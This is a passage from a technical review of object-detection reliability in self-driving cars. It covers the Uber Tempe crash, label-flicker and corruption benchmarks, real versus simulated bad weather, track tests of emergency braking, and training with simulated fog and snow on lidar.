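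Trackers can rely less on the latest label. *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (2022) found that a learned measure of similarity was much better than predicted labels at identifying objects of the same class in neighbouring frames. *Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software* (Malmström, Kullberg and colleagues, 2023) carries class information over from the previous frame, so one wrong label need not override the earlier ones. This made classification more robust, but the method was tested on wildlife-camera pictures of bears, lynx, wolves and wolverines, not on traffic.

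### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with a human operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the events from the car's data.

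Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but if the software labelled them consistently and measured their speed, it could predict that they would cross. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

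| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
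| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until the last entry, the software treated the woman as a static object each time it gave her a new label. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it, because that was the goal it assigned to anything labeled "vehicle" or "bicycle." At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her to the right, as if she were standing still. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

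The software now registered an emergency, which Uber defined as needing to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or with braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

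After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded a warning and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Uber also limited how fast braking could build up. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 *g* on that road, enough to stop in about 21 metres if the brakes acted instantly. But under Uber's limit, the car would still have been travelling at about 35 miles per hour when it reached her, even if it had started braking immediately. Uber later removed the suppression and, according to the NTSB, raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed.

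### Perception, design and supervision in Tempe

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian, which was a failure of perception. Discarding her movement history and not expecting people to cross away from crosswalks were design failures. Uber had also designed the car not to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

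Human supervision also failed. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber had recently reduced the number of operators per car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the operator-facing cameras. The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

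A steadier classifier would probably have helped, but a better design could have handled the changing labels. An object that moves steadily towards the car's lane is a hazard whether it is a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. By the formula above, ten lidar positions over one second, each accurate to 10 centimetres, would have been enough to show that the woman was walking.

Uber re-ran the sensor data from the crash with software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled the pedestrian correctly 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version both improved the labels and kept the movement history, so the result does not show which change mattered more.

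### How steady are the labels?

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured how often a classifier's label changes between nearly identical pictures. Their test set, ImageNet-P, turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames by gradually tilting, brightening or rescaling it, or making some other small change. For most sequences, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that get different labels. The flip rate is this probability divided by the figure for AlexNet, an early network.

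When the scale changed gradually, as it does when a car approaches an object, the label from the network ResNet-18 flipped between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. At ten frames a second, that would be about three changes every two seconds. Larger networks were steadier. ResNet-50's average flip rate was 58% of AlexNet's, and that of the much larger ResNeXt-101 was 43% of AlexNet's. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) later reported a further significant improvement. As in the tests with shifted pictures, many of these changes would not matter to a car. The flip rate also does not measure whether the label is right, so a network that labelled every pedestrian as a post would get a perfect score.

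Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on real video in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* They chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos, and people checked which of the ten frames on either side looked similar to it. The researchers then scored each classifier on the chosen frame and on the similar frame where it did worst, at most about 0.3 seconds away. Median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. For three detectors, average precision fell by a median of 14 points, and both their boxes and their labels got worse.

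A classifier that makes independent errors in just 1% of frames will get at least one of 20 frames wrong 18% of the time, so these figures do not mean that 10% to 16% of frames were wrong. A tracker can easily bridge errors that rare. But the same figures could also come from misclassifying a few objects for many frames in a row, which is much more dangerous.

*Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven detectors on the Waymo dataset and scored how steady their confidence and their estimates of each object's position, size and heading were from one frame to the next. Unsteady output can mislead a car even if the label is right. In one of the paper's examples, the box around a stationary vehicle shook so much that the software predicted the vehicle would merge into traffic.

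They conclude that accuracy and stability have no clear relationship, but their results for vehicles suggest otherwise. The more accurate detectors were generally more stable, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The main exception was the most accurate detector, which combined camera and lidar data but ranked seventh for stability. Training one detector to give consistent results across frames raised its stability score for vehicles from 80.5 to 86.0 out of 100. For pedestrians, the version with the highest stability score was slightly less accurate than the original.

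### Flashing emergency lights

Flashing lights cause errors that recur in a regular pattern. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car with emergency lights on its roof, then ran four publicly available detectors on the video. The detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. One detector's confidence was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on.

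In a recording from another camera, the confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, matching the rhythm a light sensor measured from the lamps. The glare changed the car's colours in the picture, and the effect was worse in the dark and varied with the lamps. With one blue set, a detector found the car in 90% of frames at a threshold of 0.9, but with a red and blue set its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames.

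None of three standard trackers prevented the drops. However, the researchers measured the confidence score, which does not show whether a tracker could have retained the car's position until the score recovered.

Feldman and colleagues did the study because of 16 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance hit parked emergency vehicles. They had no access to Tesla's detector, so they cannot say whether flashing lights caused those crashes. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to such lights.

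### How many detections are enough?

A vehicle that braked hard for every detection would often brake for nothing, so trackers wait for confirmation. The one in *Simple online and real-time tracking with occlusion handling* (2021), for example, normally starts a track only after detections in three successive frames. A more forgiving rule accepts any three detections in five frames. If the detector finds an object in each frame with probability *p*, and the frames are independent, the rule succeeds with probability

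10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

This is 99% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. The same formula gives the chance of confirming a false object. The table compares rules, assuming ten frames a second and a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour).

| Detections required in five frames | Real object, found in 90% of frames | Real object, found in 50% of frames | False object, appearing in 10% of frames | Shortest wait after first detection |
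|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | >99.9% | 97% | 41% | None |
| 2 | >99.9% | 81% | 8% | 0.1 s (2 m) |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 0.9% | 0.2 s (4 m) |
| 4 | 92% | 19% | 0.05% | 0.3 s (6 m) |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 0.001% | 0.4 s (8 m) |

Stricter rules prevent false braking, but they make the vehicle respond later to real objects and miss more of the ones that are hard to detect. Uber's one-second suppression of braking was an extreme case. At the speed of the Tempe crash, a car travels about 20 metres in that time. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour and had made other changes.

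The percentages in the table hold only if errors in different frames are independent, but real errors often share a cause that lasts for many frames. Suppose a detector finds nine pedestrians out of ten in every frame and never finds the tenth, who is wearing dark clothes at night. It still finds 90% of pedestrians in each frame, but the three-in-five rule now confirms 90% of them instead of 99%, and waiting longer does not help it find the tenth. A radar ghost that lasts for several seconds will also pass any of these rules. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of rain or snow that repeatedly shifts the measured position of an oncoming car. The resulting error in the car's estimated speed could lead an unmanned vehicle to turn left in front of it.

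Long gaps in detection are much more likely when errors persist from frame to frame. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses an object after nine misses in a row, and five more misses then lead to a crash. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the chance that any given nine consecutive frames are all misses is one in a billion. If each miss instead makes the next one 90% likely, that chance is about 4%.

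Simulated driving also suggests that the length of gaps in detection matters much more than the overall share of missed frames. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated vehicle followed another in traffic. Detecting the vehicle ahead in more frames reduced collisions only until it was detected in about 75% of them.

A longer confirmation window can confirm an object despite some missed detections, but it also confirms more false objects. If flashing lights at 1.3 cycles a second hide a car for half of each cycle, the detector misses it for about four frames in a row, and some five-frame windows will contain only one detection. A ten-frame window covers the whole cycle and would easily include three detections. But the chance of confirming the false object in the table would rise from 0.9% to 7%.

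The software can also vary how much evidence it needs. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Modal, Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a tracker trained to decide when a detection should start a track, instead of using a fixed count. A vehicle could also stop accelerating after one detection and wait for more before braking hard, so that a false alarm would slow it only slightly.

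## Measuring robustness: simulated corruptions and real bad weather

Researchers seldom have pictures of the same street, with the same cars and pedestrians, in sunshine, fog and snow, so most take recordings made in clear weather, degrade them with software and measure how far a detector's score falls. Only the quality of the data changes, so the comparison is exact. But simulated snow may not affect a detector the way real snow does, and a lower score does not always mean a more dangerous vehicle.

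### How a corruption benchmark works

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, became the model for later robustness tests. It applies 15 corruptions to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity, so each photograph has 75 degraded versions. Four corruptions imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The others are kinds of noise, blur and digital damage, such as heavy compression.

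Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same corruptions to detectors and defined two scores. Mean performance under corruption is the plain average over all 75 combinations:

mPC = (1/75) Σ *P*(*c*, *s*),

where *P*(*c*, *s*) is the detector's average precision on corruption *c* at severity *s*. Relative performance under corruption is the share of the clean score that the detector keeps:

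rPC = mPC / *P*(clean).

The rules forbid training on any of the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector performs in conditions absent from its training data. Developers can use four other corruptions to tune their models.

### What the first detector tests found

A 2019 research detector would not go into a new vehicle today, but these results show how the scores can vary. On pictures of city streets, the standard detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 36.4 on clean images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, so it kept about 33% of its performance. The same design kept 50% on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 60% on a simpler collection. Michaelis and colleagues point out that the street scenes contain many small objects. The 60% figure also comes from a more lenient score, which accepts any box with an overlap of at least 0.5.

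How much a corruption changed the pixels was a poor guide to how much it harmed detection. Detectors coped fairly well with fog and changes in brightness, which alter the whole picture but leave local detail mostly intact. Impulse noise drastically reduced their performance, even though it alters only a few pixels.

A relative score can also improve when the loss has not shrunk. On COCO, Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 to 18.2, a version with a much larger network fell from 41.3 to 23.4, and the best detector of the time fell from 50.6 to 32.7. All three lost about 18 points, but their relative scores were 50%, 57% and 65% because the better detectors started higher.

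The researchers then repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings, as Geirhos and colleagues had done for classifiers. Adding the repainted copies to the ordinary street scenes raised the score on corrupted pictures from 12.2 to 17.2, a gain of 41%, and barely changed the clean score. Training on repainted pictures alone gave lower scores than training on both sets, for clean pictures (28.5) as well as corrupted ones (14.7). But it gave a higher relative score, 52% against 47%, so anyone who chose a detector by relative score alone would have picked the worse one.

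### Corruptions for lidar and for whole vehicles

Researchers can learn little from photographs with added noise about how lidar performs or how well a vehicle locates objects in three dimensions. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested 24 detectors on 27 corruptions designed for driving data. These simulate bad weather, sensor noise, errors caused by movement, distorted or partly missing objects, and misaligned cameras and lidars.

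The table shows the percentage of clean average precision that three of the detectors kept on nuScenes, a set of recordings from a car with six cameras and a lidar. Each percentage is an average over five levels of severity.

| | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean average precision | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 94% | 14% | 92% |
| Rain | 95% | 60% | 97% |
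| Fog | 74% | 79% | 79% |
| Strong sunlight | 91% | 100% | 94% |
| Random noise in the camera image | – | 36% | 94% |
| Motion blur in the camera image | – | 48% | 95% |
| Fast-moving objects | 75% | 49% | 75% |
| Part of the lidar's view lost | 35% | – | 40% |
| Error in correcting for the car's movement | 19% | – | 40% |
| Average over all corruptions tested | 84% | 55% | 89% |

Cameras were much more fragile than lidar overall. In snow, the camera detector BEVFormer lost 86% of its performance, while the lidar detector CenterPoint lost only 6%. Fog and strong sunlight, however, harmed CenterPoint more than BEVFormer.

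The worst result for lidar came from errors in correcting for the car's own motion, not from weather. The lidar in these recordings takes a twentieth of a second to complete a sweep. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves one metre in that time, so software must shift the points to where they would have been if the car had stood still. When Dong and colleagues added small random errors to the car's estimated position and heading, the points ended up in the wrong places and CenterPoint's score fell from 59.3 to 11.0.

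Such rankings depend on how strong the researchers made each corruption. Heading errors and fog density can't be measured on a common scale, so a finding that motion errors are worse than fog applies only to the strengths tested.

Results for the same weather also vary between datasets. On KITTI, an older dataset, simulated snow reduced the score of a lidar detector called PV-RCNN from 84.4 to 52.4, or 62% of its original value. CenterPoint kept 94% of its score on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on nuScenes cope better because its recordings include rain. That may be right, but the two benchmarks also use different programs to simulate snow in lidar data, and KITTI's scoring is stricter. KITTI requires a detected car's box to overlap the correct one by at least 0.7, while nuScenes measures only the distance between their centres.

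Two other benchmarks each focus on one type of sensor. *Robo3D* (2023) applies eight corruptions to lidar data at three levels of severity, and tests both models that label every point and models that draw boxes around objects. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboBEV, which tests models that turn images from all around the car into a map seen from above. It covers 30 camera models and three that combine cameras with lidar.

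Snow and darkness did the most damage to the camera models in RoboBEV, partly because some models estimate the distance at each pixel and use those estimates to place objects on the map. Both conditions made the estimates much worse, so the models misplaced or missed the objects that depended on them. In simulated snow, BEVDepth, which uses this method, kept 21% of its score, while DETR3D, which doesn't, kept 45%.

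### Do newer detectors lose less?

Better detectors usually score higher in bad conditions too, and both Dong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues found a strong link between clean and corrupted scores. It is less clear whether better detectors lose a smaller share of their score, and RoboBEV contains a counterexample. Its score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed, and runs from 0 to 1. Sparse4D scored 0.54 on clean pictures and the older DETR3D scored 0.42. But Sparse4D kept 55% of its score under corruption while DETR3D kept 71%, so both averaged 0.30 on corrupted pictures.

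*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) tests newer detectors on the 27 corruptions of Dong and colleagues. The best score on clean data in its nuScenes comparison is 70.5, only two points above BEVFusion's in the 2023 tests. Clean performance on this dataset has therefore nearly stopped rising, and robustness has become a more useful way to tell detectors apart.

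*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares five designs that combine cameras with radar, using eight ways of disturbing the images and three of disturbing the radar points. Disturbing the images did more harm, which the paper attributes to designs that rely mainly on the camera and filter out doubtful radar data or give it little weight. Cameras therefore remain the weak point in these newer systems, though this is partly due to how engineers built them and not only to how radar behaves.

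Comparing losses across papers is risky. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that benchmarks differ in their corruptions, severity levels, model versions and scoring software, and it treats published results only as background. Dong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues each use the name "nuScenes-C" for a different set of corrupted recordings. In snow, BEVFormer kept 14% of its average precision on one set and 36% of its combined score on the other. A fair comparison of old and new detectors would use the same corrupted data and the same score. The comparisons that do so suggest that newer detectors tend to start with higher scores, but they do not show that newer detectors reliably lose a smaller share.

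### Does simulated weather predict real weather?

Results on simulated weather can depend more on how the corruption is made than on what it is called. Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021), in *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, made "snow" by turning random pixels white. The YOLOv3 detector had an average precision of 0.89 in both light and medium snow and 0.60 in heavy snow. They made "fog" by blurring the whole image, and average precision fell from 0.79 at the lowest level to 0.17 at the highest. Real fog lowers contrast with distance and blurs a nearby car less than a distant one. The experiment measures the effects of white pixels and uniform blur, and does not show that snow is safer than fog.

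A better test compares simulated weather with real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models for segmentation (labelling every pixel), not detection. The models had trained only on street scenes in good conditions. The researchers scored each model on ACDC, a set of driving pictures taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night, and on pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores correlated across models.

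| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The squared correlation between two scores is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. Scores on simulated snow account for about 75% of the variation between models in real snow, but scores on simulated fog account for only 12% in real fog, and scores on the brightness corruption for 7% at night. The low figure for night is expected, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

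Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions, when averaged, are a reliable stand-in for real bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which repeats the comparison, likewise argues that researchers need not collect images of real bad weather, but this goes too far. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, which suggests that the correlations owe a good deal to the general quality of the models. A strong model does well on most tests, which would produce a correlation even if the simulated weather looked nothing like real weather. A correlation can also be used to predict which models will do better in fog, but not how much performance any of them will lose, which an engineer needs to know when deciding whether a vehicle may drive in it.

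Robustness can also be measured on real recordings. BDD100K is a collection of 100,000 driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on its clear-weather images and found an average precision of 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. The detectors therefore kept 99% of their performance in rain, 85% in snow and 72% at night, far more than the 33% they kept under simulated corruptions of city street images.

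Real weather can still be dangerous. Many of the "rainy" pictures in BDD100K show only a wet road, and people rarely film in conditions too bad for driving. In simulated fog designed to look realistic, the street-scene detector kept 83% of its score when visibility was about 600 metres and 51% when it was about 150 metres. An average over a dataset's "rainy" pictures measures performance in typical rain, but the dangerous cases are rare and severe.

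Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D, which locates objects in three dimensions from single pictures, on the daytime part of nuScenes. Its average precision was 0.30 by day and 0.016 at night, a loss of 95%. A version trained on the dry-weather part fell from 0.30 in dry weather to 0.22 in rain. The night-time loss was much larger than the 28% on BDD100K. Different pictures and scoring rules may explain some of the gap, and a likely cause is that drawing a box around a pair of headlights is easier than judging how far away they are.

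Xie and colleagues also checked their simulated corruptions by adding them to the training images. This raised FCOS3D's combined score at night from 0.085 to 0.125, so the simulations had something in common with real darkness, but most of the gap to the daytime score of 0.39 remained.

### What an average over corruptions hides

Suppose a detector keeps 80% of its performance under 14 corruptions and none under the fifteenth. Its average is 75%, which looks better than a detector that keeps 70% under all 15. If the fifteenth corruption is glare from a low sun, the first detector will not work on many winter mornings.

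In RoboBEV, PETR and SOLOFusion each kept about 65% of their clean-image score on average, but in snow PETR kept 58% and SOLOFusion only 26%. SOLOFusion scored higher than PETR on clean images (0.54 against 0.46) but lower in snow (0.14 against 0.26). BEVerse kept 68% of its score when some of the car's cameras delivered no picture, but only 13% in the dark.

An average over pictures can also hide failures. In the pictures where moderate blur or haze most harmed the person detector MS-CNN, engineers would have had to accept 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per picture to keep detecting the person. In tests of this kind, people could barely see some of the changes that caused catastrophic drops in performance.

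One remedy is to report the worst result as well as the average. Agnihotri and colleagues did this for their segmentation models and found that the worst score among the 15 corruptions predicted performance on ACDC slightly better than the average did. But a single unrealistic corruption can determine the worst score.

Another remedy is to weight each condition by how often a vehicle meets it:

dangerous misses per hour = Σ *f*(*c*) × *m*(*c*),

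where *f*(*c*) is the share of driving time in condition *c* and *m*(*c*) is the number of dangerous misses per hour in that condition. Suppose a vehicle has one such miss in 1,000 hours of clear weather and one in 10 hours of fog, and that fog makes up 1% of its driving time. Clear weather then contributes 0.00099 misses per hour and fog 0.001. Half of the danger comes from 1% of the driving, so keeping the vehicle parked in fog would halve its overall rate. A benchmark that gives fog one fifteenth of the weight, along with frosted glass and heavy compression, cannot support this calculation. It also needs *m*(*c*), and average precision does not provide it.

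### Why average precision does not measure crash risk

A test set might contain 1,000 pedestrians, 20 of whom are in the vehicle's path and close enough to be in danger. Detector A misses only those 20. Detector B finds them but misses 200 people far off on the pavement. If neither raises any false alarms, average precision equals the share of pedestrians found, so A scores 98% and B, the safer detector, scores 80%.

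A corruption can shift errors between these groups. Blur hides small, distant objects first, which may matter little at 15 miles per hour but a great deal at 70. Mud on one side of a lens may hide everyone at the kerb, near and far. Two such corruptions could lower average precision by the same amount but affect safety quite differently.

The timing of errors also matters, since a vehicle can survive scattered misses more easily than a long gap in detection. Measuring this requires video, but most corruption benchmarks use separate frames. Aher built DRIVE-C, a set of driving clips with simulated camera faults, to address this. It has ten clean clips of about four seconds each and 600 degraded copies, which cover 12 kinds of fault at five levels of severity. Every degraded frame lines up exactly with its clean original.

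DRIVE-C cannot yet show how much worse a detector performs on degraded images, because nobody has labeled the objects in its clips. Each clip instead has a health rating between 0 and 1, based on the type and severity of the simulated fault. The rating therefore measures how strongly Aher degraded the picture, not how much harder a pedestrian became to detect. Across all the clips, the predictions of the health-rating model described earlier had a correlation of only 0.34 with these ratings. The model gave the clean clips an average rating of just 0.38.

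Vassilev and colleagues tie their measurements more directly to driving. In their simulations, published in February 2026, a car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The average confidence of five detectors had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of the sign, 25.55 metres, and could not drop below 0.75 after that. They ran 972 combinations of weather, sun position and obstacles, then 1,056 more with harsher settings.

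Many runs passed, but besides fog and low sun, a parked ambulance that hid part of the sign also caused a failure, even on a clear day. Average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and did not pass the 0.75 threshold until the car was within 13.55 metres. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and passed the threshold at about 12.5 metres.

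The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign while a person stood partly in front of it. At 10 miles per hour, confidence was high from about 28 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and then recovered. At 25 miles per hour, it stayed near zero until the car was closer than its stopping distance of 19 metres, and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. With a half-second delay and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car that began to respond there would still be travelling at about 13 miles per hour when it reached the sign. A human driver was in control in both runs.

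This criterion is closer to what matters than average precision, but the results do not give a failure rate for real vehicles. The study covers one kind of object and only two real drives. The five detectors were trained on everyday photographs rather than driving data, and they used a single camera with no lidar or map. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator simplifies the weather and leaves out the motion blur of a fast car. Other studies can still use the method, which checks for each condition whether a detection comes early enough and lasts.

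### Track tests of emergency braking

A track test directly measures whether the car stops or hits the target. The published tests mostly cover automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that brakes when a collision is imminent. They use ordinary cars, which have fewer sensors than a robotaxi, and each car's score depends on its braking rules as well as its perception.

AAA, the US motoring association, tested pedestrian detection in four saloons in 2019: a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry. At 20 miles per hour in daylight, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs. When a child dummy darted out from between two parked cars, 89% of runs ended in a collision. AAA found the systems ineffective at night. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to cars on sale now.

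In 2021 AAA tested automatic braking for a stopped car while a device sprayed water over the windscreen to imitate moderate to heavy rain. The test cars hit the target in 17% of runs at 25 miles per hour and 33% of runs at 35. The device wet the glass in front of the camera but did not fill the air ahead with water, so the test reproduced only part of the effect of rain. According to the British outdoor measurements described earlier, water on the glass is the part that affects a camera most.

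In tests reported in 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, drove three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips like those on road workers' uniforms. Across all the runs, a Honda CR-V hit the dummy 84% of the time and a Mazda CX-5 88% of the time, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once.

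Reflective strips make a person easier for human drivers to recognise, but they made detection worse in the Honda and the Mazda. The tests did not establish why, though bright strips may saturate parts of the image or break the outline of a body into shapes that the classifier has not learned to connect. The Subaru's result shows that a production car can detect the same dummy in the same clothes. None of the corruption benchmarks above includes reflective clothing, so a detector could do well on all of them and still miss a road worker at night.

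## Training methods and larger models: how much robustness they add

Training on snow is the obvious remedy for a detector that fails in it, but labelled recordings of snow are scarce. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) notes that large driving datasets still contain relatively little bad weather. Engineers therefore alter clear-weather recordings to look like bad weather, clean up degraded data before it reaches the detector, or start from a model already trained on a much larger and more varied collection of images.

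### Training on altered images

Data augmentation randomly alters training images, for example by adding noise or blur, but keeps their correct labels. The network has to learn features that survive these changes. The extra work happens during training, so it doesn't slow the detector when the vehicle is driving.

Training a network on altered pictures works very well for the alterations used. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of the ResNet-50 network to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as car, bicycle and dog. Each copy learned from pictures with one kind of distortion, and on that distortion it easily beat people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. A single network could also learn eight distortions at once.

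Little of this carried over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did barely better than guessing on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people. The researchers then trained networks on every distortion except one kind of noise. These networks scored 11% to 14% on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise and 6% for guessing.

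*Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2023) cites a similar result for blur, where training on one type did not prepare a network for others. Training on the repainted street scenes described earlier did improve a detector's score on corruptions it had never trained on. But the noise experiments show that a network that handles many conditions may still fail on a new one.

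### Simulating fog and snow on real lidar scans

*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) adds simulated fog to lidar scans recorded in clear weather. For each point, the program calculates how much the fog would weaken the object's echo and how strong an echo the fog would return along the same beam. The stronger echo determines where the point appears, as in the *FogDrive* simulation described earlier.

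Researchers trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scans, with and without added simulated fog of random density, and tested them on 786 scenes recorded in real dense fog. The table shows each detector's average precision in the real fog after training without and with the simulated fog.

| Detector | Cars, dense fog | Pedestrians, dense fog | Cars, clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 → 47.4 | 41.9 → 40.7 | 77.1 → 76.8 |
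| PointRCNN | 45.0 → 48.0 | 38.4 → 43.5 | 76.5 → 76.6 |
| SECOND | 43.0 → 44.0 | 35.4 → 37.1 | 75.2 → 76.0 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 → 42.8 | 39.3 → 38.3 | 73.8 → 73.9 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 → 39.1 | 25.4 → 29.5 | 74.6 → 74.6 |

The training barely reduced performance in clear weather, but for cars it closed only 3% to 13% of the gap between clear weather and dense fog. Two of the five detectors became worse at finding pedestrians. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the two tests used different scenes. Much of it is probably impossible to close through training, because fog keeps some echoes from returning to the sensor.

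A follow-up, *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022), simulates individual snowflakes at random positions around the sensor and calculates how much of each beam they block and reflect. It also models wet roads, which reflect the laser away from the sensor, so that points on the road disappear. Adding these effects to one training scan in ten raised all seven tested detectors' scores in real heavy snow by 0.5 to 2.1 points. PV-RCNN gained the most, rising from 39.7 to 41.8, and no detector lost more than half a point in clear weather.

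In the same experiment, training on simulated fog did not reliably help detectors in heavy snow. PV-RCNN's score fell from 39.7 to 38.2. Of the other six detectors, three got slightly worse, two got slightly better and one did not change. Geirhos and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect with noise, but this result comes from real weather.

Simulations of a particular kind of weather can still get its details wrong. Hahner and colleagues set the strength of the fog's echo from visibility alone, but real fogs with the same visibility can have droplets of different sizes. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* found that modelling droplet sizes explicitly made little difference in moderate fog but changed detection scores in dense fog.

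### Cleaning the data before detection

Engineers can try to remove rain from the image instead of training the detector to cope with it. Kotyan and Vargas cite a study in which this improved recognition, but they note that each such method handles only one kind of distortion. A vehicle would need a separate method for each kind and would have to choose the right one.

Cleaning lidar data can also remove points from real objects. The snowfall study tested a standard filter that deletes isolated points as likely snowflakes. With the filter, all seven detectors did worse in heavy snow than without it, and their scores in clear weather fell by 2.7 to 4.5 points. A distant pedestrian also produces only a few scattered lidar points, so the filter probably deleted some of those.

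A more cautious filter from Hahner and colleagues did better in fog by keeping only the points where the strongest and last echoes of a pulse agreed. A disagreement usually means one of the echoes came from fog. The filter raised car scores in dense fog by 0.2 to 0.6 points without retraining and improved pedestrian detection for four of the five detectors. It removes false points but does not recover the objects behind them.

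### Adapting to new conditions

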